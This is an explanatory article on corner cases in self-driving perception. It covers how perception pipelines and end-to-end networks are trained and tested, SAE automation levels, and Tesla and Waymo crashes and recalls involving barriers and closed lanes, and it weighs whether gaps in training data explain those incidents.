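# Corner cases in self-driving perception: barriers across lane markings and the limits of training-data coverage

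## How a driving system learns to see the road

A self-driving car is following a motorway lane by keeping a steady distance from a painted line. Ahead, a row of construction barriers crosses the line and closes the lane. The line continues beyond the barriers, so a car that keeps following it will hit them.

A driving system's *perception system* turns sensor data into lanes, objects and free space, and other software then chooses a path. Modern perception systems consist mostly of neural networks, whose behaviour depends more on example scenes than on hand-written rules, so they can produce wrong outputs for scenes that were rare in the examples. A rare, safety-relevant situation of this kind is a *corner case*, though researchers define the term differently. Scenes with barriers across lane markings have occurred on public roads. Whether more examples would have helped depends partly on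 the design of the software, because a car can hit a barrier that its perception system has correctly detected.

### One camera frame through the pipeline

The traditional design is a *modular pipeline*, a chain of separate programs that each pass their results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the usual order as sensing, localisation on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control.

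A driving system receives each camera frame as a grid of pixels. A convolutional neural network passes small filters over the grid, and each filter responds to a particular local pattern wherever it appears in the image. Early layers typically respond to edges, and later layers combine edges into parts of objects and then into whole objects. Engineers designed such features by hand in older vision software, as Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, but a convolutional network learns its filter values during training.

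*Lane detection* finds the painted lines in the frame and returns them as curves, along with the car's position between them. In the barrier scene, a lane detector can do this perfectly and still return a curve that runs through the barriers, because the paint continues past them. Its output contains no information about whether the lane is open.

An *object detector* returns a list of rectangles, each with a class name ("car", "pedestrian") and a confidence score. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO produce all the rectangles in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the image and then classify them, which takes longer but generally gives better results. In both designs, the rectangles mark positions in a flat image that doesn't record depth, so the software still has to estimate how far away a barrier is.

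*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel, such as drivable area, pedestrian or building. This suits a long row of barriers better than a rectangle does, because a rectangle around a diagonal row also includes a lot of open road. In the output, the barrier pixels should interrupt the drivable area.

The system then combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, a step called *fusion*. Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in three dimensions. In 2019, Grigorescu and colleagues wrote that the most advanced lidar units were accurate to about 3 centimetres, and that a car at high speed needs a range of 200 metres or more. Lidar works in the dark, where cameras perform poorly, but heavy rain degrades it.

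One common form for the fused result is an *occupancy grid*, which divides the space around the car into cells and gives each cell a probability that something fills it. This is useful for detecting the barrier because the software can mark a cell as occupied without identifying the object in it. But in the systems that Grigorescu and colleagues survey, neural networks that process the camera and lidar data often produce these probabilities, so a gap in the training examples can affect the grid too.

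Many systems also compare sensor data with a high-definition map that stores the lanes in advance, so the perception system has less to work out from the sensors alone. If the map was made before construction closed a lane, it still shows that lane as open.

Prediction then forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning computes a trajectory that avoids collisions, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The planner uses only the output of the earlier stages, so it cannot plan around a barrier that no rectangle, pixel class or occupied cell represents. Even when the barrier is represented, the car may still hit it, depending on how the planner weighs an obstacle against a clear lane marking and how much confidence it requires before braking. A crash report that mentions only the collision does not show which of these failures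 occurred, and extra training images of barriers would directly address only the missing detection.

### End-to-end networks

Splitting the work this way makes each module easier to test and replace, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the interfaces between modules brittle. Developers may tune a detector to a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner may receive summaries that are late or missing detail from the original sensor data.

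An *end-to-end* system is trained to go from sensor data to driving as one problem. In the simplest version, a single network maps the camera image to a steering angle. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes a slightly richer version, conditional imitation learning, in which the network takes an image, some measurements from the car and a command such as "turn left", and returns an action. The command is necessary because the correct steering at a junction depends on where the car is going.

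Most current research systems have more internal structure than that. Guan and colleagues point out that many influential designs keep lanes, objects and occupancy as internal stages. UniAD, for example, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and occupancy, all organised around the final plan. Such a system is end-to-end because training uses errors in the planned path to adjust every stage that produced it.

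Commercial systems vary widely in design. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the entire stack from camera input to vehicle controls with one neural network and removed thousands of lines of rule-based code. Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent company, combines data from cameras, lidar and radar.

Nebot and Berrio Perez write that end-to-end networks trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond appropriately to construction zones and other unusual scenes that nobody programmed explicitly. They concede that a network trained to imitate drivers can struggle with rare cases, because relevant examples are sparse or absent and because people react inconsistently in odd situations. They propose further training on edge cases collected from the fleet and on simulated ones, including unusual construction layouts.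 Removing hand-written rules probably makes the system more dependent on examples, since no separate rule about obstacles remains to catch what the network misses, unless the developer adds a safety monitor. Without an intermediate list of objects to inspect, an engineer also cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the barrier or detected it and drove on.

### Training on labelled examples

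Most of the perception networks described above learn through *supervised training*. The developer collects examples, each pairing an input $x_i$, such as a camera frame, with a label $y_i$, the correct answer. People create the labels by drawing rectangles around objects for object detection, or by marking the class of every pixel for segmentation. Imitation learning takes almost no labeling work, because the label is whatever the human driver did with the wheel and pedals at that moment.

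The network $R$ has adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$, and training looks for the weights that make the average error over the $m$ examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(R(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ is the *loss*, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. (Grigorescu and colleagues omit the factor $1/m$ from the sum, which doesn't change the best weights.) For a quantity such as a distance, the loss can be the squared difference between the output and the label. For classes, it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the examples in small batches, changing the weights slightly each time in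 the direction that lowers the loss.

Every example has the same weight in this average, so ten barrier frames in a million can add very little to it.

The labels also fix what the network can output. The developer chooses a list of classes before labeling begins, and a standard classifier gives each class a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. The network therefore either assigns an object outside the list to one of the listed classes or treats it as background, in which case an object detector draws no rectangle around it. A plastic barrier is easy to add to the list, but a barrier lying on its side, or a concrete block with a tarpaulin over it, may not fit any class well. A list of object classes also does not express relations between objects, such as a barrier standing across a line that the car is following.

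### What a test score covers

A network with millions of weights can do well on its training examples partly by memorising them. Developers therefore measure its performance on a *held-out test set*, a set of examples not used in training.

The usual measure for detection and segmentation is *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. Grigorescu and colleagues compare detectors on the Pascal VOC 2012 benchmark, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 for accepting a rectangle as correct. The benchmark's twenty classes include cars, buses, people, sofas and potted plants, but not traffic barriers, so a detector could score perfectly without ever detecting a barrier.

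A benchmark built from street scenes avoids that absurdity but has a subtler form of the same limit. The *training distribution* is the mix of scenes from which the training examples came, including how much of the driving was in dry daylight, in rain or on motorways, and how little was through roadworks at night. Developers commonly split one collection of recordings into a training set and a test set, so both have the same mix. The average test score is then a sound estimate of the average score on further scenes from that mix, but it does not guarantee similar performance in a city, season or type of roadworks that the recording cars never encountered.

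A test can miss failures on rare scenes even when its scenes are drawn in the right proportions. If a barrier crosses the followed line in one scene out of 100,000, and the test set holds 10,000 independently drawn scenes, the chance that it contains no such scene is $(1 - 0.00001)^{10000}$, or about 90%. Even in a much larger test set that happens to contain these scenes at exactly their true rate, a network that fails on all of them loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, and nobody would notice a drop from 99.000% to 98.999%.

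Systems that output a path face a further gap between testing and real driving. *Open-loop* testing, which is popular and easy to run, replays recorded drives and measures how far the planned path deviates from the one the human driver took. Because the planned path never changes what the car meets next, the test doesn't capture how errors compound on the road. A car that drifts slightly ends up in a position that good drivers rarely occupy and that the training data therefore rarely shows, so its next output is likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues conclude that open-loop distance scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving. Newer benchmarks use *closed-loop* simulation, in which the system's steering affects what it meets next, and deliberately include rare scenarios.

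### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The consequences of a missed barrier depend on who is supposed to be watching the road. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The 2021 text, which it shares with the standards body ISO, appears in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The levels are based on the roles the designer assigned to the human and the machine, whatever either does in practice, so a person assigned to drive is still the driver while looking at a phone.

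At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises constantly and handles whatever the system does not. Carmakers and journalists often call this *driver assistance*, although SAE reserves that label for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed. SAE calls a system at Level 3 or above an *automated driving system*, which performs the whole driving task without supervision. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, but must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 28 metres per second. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop without help.

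In the iTeh Standards text, SAE's term "system failure" excludes temporary lapses by a Level 1 or Level 2 feature that result from its inherent design limits. Under this definition, a driver-assistance system that never reacts to a barrier across its lane may be working as designed.

A system's design also includes its *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which its developer intends it to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and hours of the day. The SAE definition, as quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), also covers the "presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics". Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways with good lane markings and no construction. A scene with barriers across lane markings lies outside that domain, so the developer could deliberately leave such scenes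 out of the training data.

Under the University of York's guidance on safety assurance, a vehicle should detect when its defined operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping. To detect that a work zone has begun, the car must recognise cones, signs or barriers, so excluding work zones from its operating conditions still leaves it dependent on perception.

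### What is on the road in 2026

Driver assistance is the most common kind of driving system. More than two million Ford vehicles had the company's hands-free BlueCruise system or parts of it in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. A system that covers a whole trip through a city can still be Level 2. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Mercedes system that drives from start to destination under the driver's direct supervision.

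Level 3 cars are rare and becoming rarer. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and expects Mercedes to drop its system from two models. It attributes the decline to high cost, the manufacturer's liability and the narrow conditions in which the systems can operate. Until recently, they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways.

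Unsupervised driving has grown mainly through robotaxis. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, based on state regulatory data. Tesla runs a smaller service. Its two-seat Cybercab began public rides in Austin in September and in Dallas in November, according to *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), an article on the Tesla-focused site Teslarati. Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who notices a barrier across the lane cannot steer around it.

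## Four cases of blocked lanes and what caused them

Cars have driven into barriers, gates and closed lanes, both with a driver supervising and with nobody at the wheel. A common explanation is that the scene was too unusual for the software or, in the strongest version, that the car crashed because it had never seen such a scene. Jacobs opens *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* by saying that the challenge for autonomous vehicles has never been ordinary driving but "edge cases".

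That explanation depends on three claims: the scene was missing from the training data, the perception system missed the obstacle as a result, and the car would have avoided the obstacle if the system had detected it. Each claim can be checked against two cases involving Tesla cars and two involving Waymo's robotaxis, although the quality of the evidence varies a lot.

### A construction barrier near Dallas, 2017

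In late February 2017, a Tesla Model S hit a barrier that closed its lane on a divided highway near Dallas. The owner wrote on Reddit that he had been in the left of two lanes with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, switched on. He said the car "misread the road" and gave no warning before it hit the barrier. The airbags deployed, and he walked away with bruises. *Watch a Tesla Model S Crash Into a Barrier on Autopilot* (Brown, 2017) places the crash in Grapevine, Texas, while *Old-school Autopilot Users Are Still Crashing for the Same Reasons* (Willems) names the road as the Sam Rayburn Tollway.

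A dashcam in a following car filmed a Tesla crashing into construction barriers that gradually closed the left lane. Traffic was supposed to shift to the right. According to Morris (2017), in *New Tesla Crash Footage Shows Autopilot’s Still Not Perfect*, workers had barely obscured the original centre stripe and had marked the new course with much less obvious reflective markers. The old stripe ran straight into the barrier, and the Tesla followed it.

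Autoblog, a car news site, quotes the driver, who guessed instead that the road curved right and the sensors didn't catch the curve. The two accounts could both be true, because the old stripe went straight on and a car following it would have missed the curve.

This explains the steering but not the absence of braking. Autoblog cites Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, as saying that Tesla's automatic emergency braking was not meant to engage when there was an alternative to braking, which here was moving into the open lane. Morris adds that first-generation Autopilot was not built to change lanes to avoid a collision. If both descriptions are right, the brakes did not engage because a driver could steer around the barrier, but Autopilot could not, so only the driver could have avoided it. Neither article cites a Tesla document for these design rules, so they are plausible but not established.

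The only evidence for this case is one video, one driver's post and press reports based on them. None of the reports quotes the car's logs, and even the claim that Autopilot was on comes from the driver.

### Mountain View, 2018

A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 is much better documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, recovered data from the car and published its findings in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

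A Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. Ahead, its lane and a left exit lane separated around a *gore*, a triangle of paved road between two white lines that is not meant for traffic. The gore was 630 feet (192 metres) long. A crash attenuator, a device that crushes to soften an impact, stood at its wide end in front of a concrete barrier. The obstacle was between two lines that a lane-keeping system could misidentify as the edges of a lane, rather than across the line of an ordinary lane.

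The table combines the logged speeds and distances with the lane-line tracking that Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reports from the NTSB's findings.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Distance to attenuator | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 65.7 mph (106 km/h) | 938 ft (286 m) | The Tesla follows another car about 84 ft ahead and tracks both lines of its lane |
| 5.9 | 64.1 mph (103 km/h) | 560 ft (171 m) | Autopilot steers left towards the gore, with no hands detected on the wheel |
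| About 5 | 63 mph (102 km/h) | About 470 ft (143 m) | Autopilot loses the lane lines and begins following lines to the left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 mph (100 km/h) | 375 ft (114 m) | The car is inside the gore, detects no car ahead and starts accelerating towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| About 3.5 | About 62 mph (100 km/h) | About 340 ft (104 m) | Autopilot tracks the two lines of the gore, with the car nearly centred between them |
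| 0.9 | 68.4 mph (110 km/h) | 92 ft (28 m) | No warning and no braking so far |
| 0 | 70.8 mph (114 km/h) | 0 | Impact |

In the log, the wheel turned left slightly before the car reportedly lost the lane lines. The published log has one reading per second and the tracking times are approximate, so it is unclear whether the car steered left because it had lost the lines.

The NTSB could not determine exactly why the car steered as it did. The line between the car's lane and the gore was worn along the first half of the gore, while the line on the gore's far side was clearer. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its estimate of the lane, had picked up the clearer line on the left, or both. The sun was low and slightly left of where the camera pointed, but investigators who drove the route a few days later could easily see the lines. The NTSB attributed the steering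 to limitations in the car's image-processing software.

Once inside the gore, the car behaved roughly as a lane-keeping system should between two clear lines. In a lawsuit by the driver's family, Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak testified in July 2023 that "as long as there are painted lane lines, the system will follow them," according to The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla’s Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024). He also testified that Autopilot did not use a map to check whether a road was suitable. The car accelerated because cruise control, which had been holding it back behind another vehicle, no longer detected that vehicle and returned to the speed the driver had set.

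Tesla's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were separate from Autopilot and combined radar and camera data. They were meant to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the NTSB found that they "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, tested such systems only against vehicle targets and only up to 45 mph, so no federal test would have revealed the omission. The published log values don't list detected objects, so the finding that the attenuator went undetected seems to rest on the systems' design and the absence of any warning or braking.

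The driver did nothing to avoid the attenuator either. A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. He knew about the problem at this junction. Logs from 27 February and 19 March show Autopilot steering left in what appeared to be the same area, and each time he steered back within two seconds. After the March incident, he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

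Lawyers for his family, citing Tesla's internal data, counted eleven such swerves in the months before the crash. According to The Washington Post, the car corrected itself seven times and the driver had to intervene the other four. The NTSB counted fewer because it searched only 15 days of data, and only the hour of his morning commute.

Eleven days before the crash, a man driving a Toyota Prius entered the same gore, hit the same attenuator at more than 75 mph, and survived. The collision crushed the attenuator, but the highway patrol did not report the damage to the state's road department, whose workers discovered it eight days later. They had not replaced the attenuator when the Tesla hit it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

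The NTSB named Autopilot's steering into the gore and the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed the driver's failure to overreliance on Autopilot and likely distraction by the game, and listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

On 14 March, Tesla released an update meant to improve the recognition of faded lane markings. It tried 13 times to send the update to this car before the crash, but the connection was too poor. Another update, in June 2018, added a function called "Drivable Space", which uses the camera to find a boundary of the free road ahead. When the car approaches that boundary, the function sounds a chime and brakes as hard as possible, even for some objects that the system cannot identify. Tesla intended it mainly to warn drivers and make impacts less severe, so it might not have stopped the car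 in time at Mountain View.

### Waymo cars and gates, 2022 to 2024

Waymo's cars drive without human supervision, so a distracted driver cannot account for their collisions. In May 2024, NHTSA asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told the agency about nine more that happened between February and December 2024. Nobody was injured in any of the 16.

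The main record is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Manufacturers write these reports themselves, so this one is Waymo's own account. The word "recall" is slightly misleading, because Waymo owned all 1,212 affected cars and had updated their software by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it decided to file.

Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response after detection. Hypothetically, the software might place a thin chain in the wrong position, which would be a detection fault, or it might locate a gate correctly but expect it to open, which would be a response fault. The filing does not specify which fault caused any of the collisions, and the field for describing the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported".

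Waymo wrote that when NHTSA's inquiry began, it had already identified such collisions as an area for improvement and had software updates in progress. According to Waymo, the version released on 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but the filing gives no rates. At least one of the reported collisions happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still rolling out the update. The filing doesn't identify the software on that car.

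### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026

A later Waymo recall, in June 2026, concerned driverless freeway trips. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

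Elliot Slade, a passenger during one of the May events, told a local television station that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, then accelerated to about 70 mph along the construction lane (The Washington Times, 2026). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo first filed its recall of 3,871 vehicles on 17 June, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The report described a system that could enter freeway construction zones at speed because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. As in the recall over gates, Waymo left the description of the cause blank. By writing "and/or", Waymo left open whether the system had failed to recognize the zone, which would be a fault in perception, or had set the wrong priority, which would be a fault in the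 decision that followed, or both.

The first version of the filing gave little detail about the promised software improvements, but Waymo described them in NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Updates began on 16 June and reached every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Freeway trips had started to resume on 25 June.

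The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who called the operations an "imminent hazard". The DMV also noted that the incidents happened after Waymo's corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

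Waymo responded that the construction-zone entries had involved no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway trips in its other markets. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company also filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy. The June remedy was therefore incomplete at best. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it reduced the problem without published figures for how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it.

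### Had the cars never seen such a scene?

None of these records describes the training data, so the claim that a scene was missing from it can't be confirmed in any of the four cases. The table shows that the other two claims are not much better supported.

| Case | The scene was missing from the training data | The perception system missed the obstacle | The car would have avoided an obstacle it had registered |
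|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2017 | Open | Open | Doubtful, if press accounts of the design are right |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Open | Supported, but the NTSB attributes the miss to design | Doubtful at that speed |
| Waymo and gates, 2022–2024 | Open | Open | Open, since Waymo may have hit objects it had detected |
| Waymo in Phoenix, April 2026 | Open | Supported for the closure signs | Open |
| Waymo in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Open | Open | Contradicted, if wrong priority was the cause |
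| Waymo near Burlingame, November 2026 | Open, but the fleet had met such closures before | Open | Open |

A stripe that runs into a temporary barrier, as near Dallas, is plausibly rare in recorded driving, but crash attenuators are not rare. In its report on Mountain View, the NTSB compared that crash with three others involving Autopilot, in which Teslas hit a fire truck and the sides of two semitrailers, and noted that objects of these types are common on the roads. If the training data contained no attenuators, the reason was probably a choice about what the system should detect, rather than a shortage of attenuators to film.

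Waymo's cars had already encountered a closed road in April 2024, when one returning to its San Francisco depot at night pulled over in an area blocked by cones at a Highway 101 ramp and others followed it in. Six Waymos got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo said the first car could not take another route because the only alternative was the freeway, where the company then required a human driver. By that account, the car ended up among the cones because it had no other permitted route, whether or not it had detected them.

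By November 2026, Waymo had reviewed at least 13 entries into freeway construction zones and had changed its software in response. The statement that its cars had "never seen such a scene" is therefore false if "seen" means encountered by the fleet. It could still be true of the training data, because a recording has no effect on a network until developers select it for training. The data may also have held some examples but too few to change the network's behaviour, or the Burlingame closure may have looked unlike the earlier ones. These weaker versions of the data-gap explanation are more plausible, but Waymo hasn't published the evidence needed to support them.

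The Mountain View crash is the strongest evidence of a missed obstacle. The car's emergency braking was meant for vehicles, so adding pictures of attenuators to a training set would not have helped unless Tesla had also decided that the braking should respond to them.

The data-gap explanation is more convincing for the lane lines at Mountain View than for the attenuator. The camera software misjudged which lines bounded the lane at a place where one line was worn and the other was clear. More examples of worn lines beside a gore might well have improved that judgement, and Tesla's update for faded markings was aimed at this kind of error. But the driver passed the junction several times a week, and according to the family's lawyers the car corrected most of its eleven swerves by itself. The scene therefore seems to have been borderline for the software, so that small changes in light, traffic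 or position could alter the result.

The fire-truck crash shows most clearly that a car can register an obstacle and still fail to avoid it. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following another car in Culver City, California, when that car changed lanes to get around a fire truck parked diagonally across the lane. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. Its collision warning system detected a stationary object and alerted the driver about 0.49 seconds before impact, but the emergency braking never activated. At 31 mph, a car covers about 7 metres in that time, so braking would at best have softened the impact.

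At Mountain View, earlier detection would not necessarily have led to braking either. According to the NTSB, neither the warning nor the emergency braking was designed or tested to work consistently above 50 mph, and the car hit the attenuator at 71 mph. The owner's manual also warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary objects above 50 mph when a vehicle ahead moved out of the way. But the NTSB attributed the lack of a warning, the lack of braking and the acceleration to the failure to detect the attenuator, which implies that detection would have changed something, though not necessarily enough to save the driver.

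### Rival explanations

The other explanations for these events concern the road, the driver and the software's design. Most are compatible with one another, and some explain only part of an event.

Poor road marking contributed near Dallas, where workers had left the old stripe visible, and probably at Mountain View, where the line was worn. Human drivers also hit the Mountain View attenuator at least five times in the three years before the Tesla did, and another hit it two months afterwards. The crash records don't establish why those drivers went into the gore, so they are weak evidence about the paint, but they do show that the site was dangerous even without Autopilot.

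However, better paint might not have prevented the crash. Four months later, the state painted chevrons inside the gore, and the NTSB asked Tesla whether such markings would have kept the car out. Tesla answered that they would not have affected the steering with the software then installed, but might help newer versions tell a gore from a lane. The older software evidently did not use a marking that drivers learn to recognise, and Tesla did not explain whether the cause was missing training examples, a missing label category or something else.

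Road marking is a less convincing explanation for the Waymo events. The Phoenix ramps had closure signs, and the Bay Area lane had cones.

The driver's inattention explains why a steering error at Mountain View became a fatal crash, but not why the car made the error. The driver had corrected the same kind of error on two earlier mornings. Journalists who watched the Dallas video concluded that the driver there should have noticed the barriers in time. This is a fair point about responsibility for a Level 2 system, but it is less useful as an engineering explanation because people are poor at supervising automation that usually works. The NTSB concluded that steering-wheel sensors, which detect only whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly, don't measure attention effectively. Under the conditions of the Mountain View trip, Autopilot would have shown its first hands-off warning only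 after three minutes. NTSB (2026) again listed the limitations of driver monitoring as a safety issue, this time in an investigation of crashes involving Ford's system.

The best explanation for the car's path near Dallas is that its lane-following system did what its developer built it to do. This also explains the last few seconds at Mountain View, when Autopilot held the car between the two lines of the gore, but not the initial turn to the left. Phatak's testimony supports this explanation unusually directly, since engineers seldom describe such design decisions under oath. When lawyers asked him about the NTSB's advice to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot, he answered that Tesla already did so by limiting it to roads with lane lines. A closed lane with its old paint intact meets that condition.

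Waymo's spokeswoman told The Washington Post in 2024 that the company had designed its system knowing that lane markings can move, be hidden or disappear. Simple lane-following is therefore unlikely to explain how Waymo's cars behaved, although a system designed for changed markings can still mishandle them.

The Tesla's steering error at Mountain View went uncorrected because of limits on its emergency braking. An emergency brake that responds to any solid object in the path would have given the car a second chance to avoid the crash, even though it had misidentified the lane. Tesla's later Drivable Space function came closer to this design by reacting to the end of the free road, whatever object was there. The NTSB recommended that federal tests include roadside safety hardware. The evidence that braking limits mattered is weaker for Dallas, because the account of when the brakes would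 engage is second-hand.

A wrong priority between hazards is the most distinctive explanation for the May 2026 events because Waymo itself proposed it. The company did not identify the "other freeway hazards" that its cars were avoiding. If the nearest hazard was merging traffic, for example, the planner might have treated a gap between cones as the safer way out. Slade's description of converging lanes fits that possibility, but it is one passenger's impression and doesn't show what the software had detected. Waymo's remedy doesn't show whether recognition or priorities were at fault either, since the company changed both in the same round of updates. Logs showing whether the cars had detected the cones before driving between them would help distinguish the two explanations, but Waymo has not published any.

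## What counts as a corner case

Scenes that companies and researchers call corner cases may be rare on the road, rare in the training data, dangerous, or simply mishandled by the software. These properties often occur together, but not always. In 2026, for example, Waymo's cars mishandled several closed freeway lanes, although such closures are not rare for a fleet of nearly 4,000 cars.

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, reports that some researchers use "corner case" for rare combinations of input values and others for any input that makes a system behave wrongly. The British standards body BSI uses the first sense in *Corner case* (2020), which defines the term as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values within a scenario". A barrier across the line that a car is following fits this definition well, because the position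 of the barrier and the course of the line can each be ordinary while the combination is rare. BSI's original wording, from January 2020, also required each value to be within the system's capabilities. Under that wording, this barrier would not have been a corner case for a car that could not recognise barriers anywhere.

The survey defines a corner case as a situation in which the system behaves wrongly. Under this definition, the barrier is a corner case for a car that drives into it but not for one that stops, so nobody can classify the scene before running the software on it. The definition also leaves unclear what "wrong" means for a system that works as designed, such as Tesla's emergency braking, which was never meant to react to a crash attenuator.

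In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) used wrong behaviour as a practical test for corner cases. Two people shared control of one simulated car. One saw only the output of a segmentation network, while a safety driver saw the normal picture and took over whenever the driving looked dangerous. Each takeover marked a potential corner case, and the computer saved the three seconds before it.

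If the network labelled the barrier as road, the person relying on its output would drive towards it and the safety driver would take over. With a correct label, that person would steer around the barrier and no scene would be saved. The test isolates failures of perception because a person does the steering, whereas a lane-following planner might hit the barrier even with correct output. The result also depends heavily on the network. Kowol and colleagues deliberately stopped training after five passes through the data, and takeovers then came every 3.34 km on average. Some of these takeovers may not have been informative, since drivers could record boredom as the reason.

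### An unpredictable object in the car's path

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. Several later papers build on this definition. An aircraft that suddenly appears in the camera image is unpredictable, but it usually isn't a corner case because it is usually irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path is a relevant object, but isn't a corner case because the location is irrelevant.

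The barrier is clearly in a relevant location, and nothing in the wording excludes it as a relevant object. It drops out in the first implementation, however. There, a segmentation network assigns each pixel $i$ of frame $t$ a class $m_t(i)$ from a list of 19. Another network predicts the frame from the preceding ones, and the error $e_t(i)$ is the difference between the predicted and actual pixel. The detector then keeps only the errors that belong to a set of relevant classes $S_{\mathrm{rel}}$:

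$$e_{t,\mathrm{rel}}(i) = \begin{cases} e_t(i) & \text{if } m_t(i) \in S_{\mathrm{rel}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The detector scores the frame by squaring these errors, giving more weight to pixels near the bottom of the image, where objects are usually closer, and adding up the results.

The set $S_{\mathrm{rel}}$ contains eight mobile classes: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. The full list has no class for barriers, and its nearest matches are probably "fence", "wall" and "traffic sign", all outside the set. A barrier that the network labels as a fence therefore adds zero to the score, even if it fills the image. It would add to the score only if the network misclassified it as a mobile object, such as a truck.

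Bolte and colleagues describe the restriction to mobile objects as a limit of that particular study, so a later version could include barriers. But a stationary barrier might still get a low score, because it grows smoothly from frame to frame when seen from a car moving at a steady speed, and a good prediction network should predict that. Bolte and colleagues deliberately leave out predictable situations, arguing that a driving system will naturally respond to them adequately. The barrier is a counterexample, because a car can have an entirely predictable view of an obstacle and still hit it when the software is following a line, much as the Tesla at Mountain View held its course towards a stationary attenuator.

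### Levels and layers

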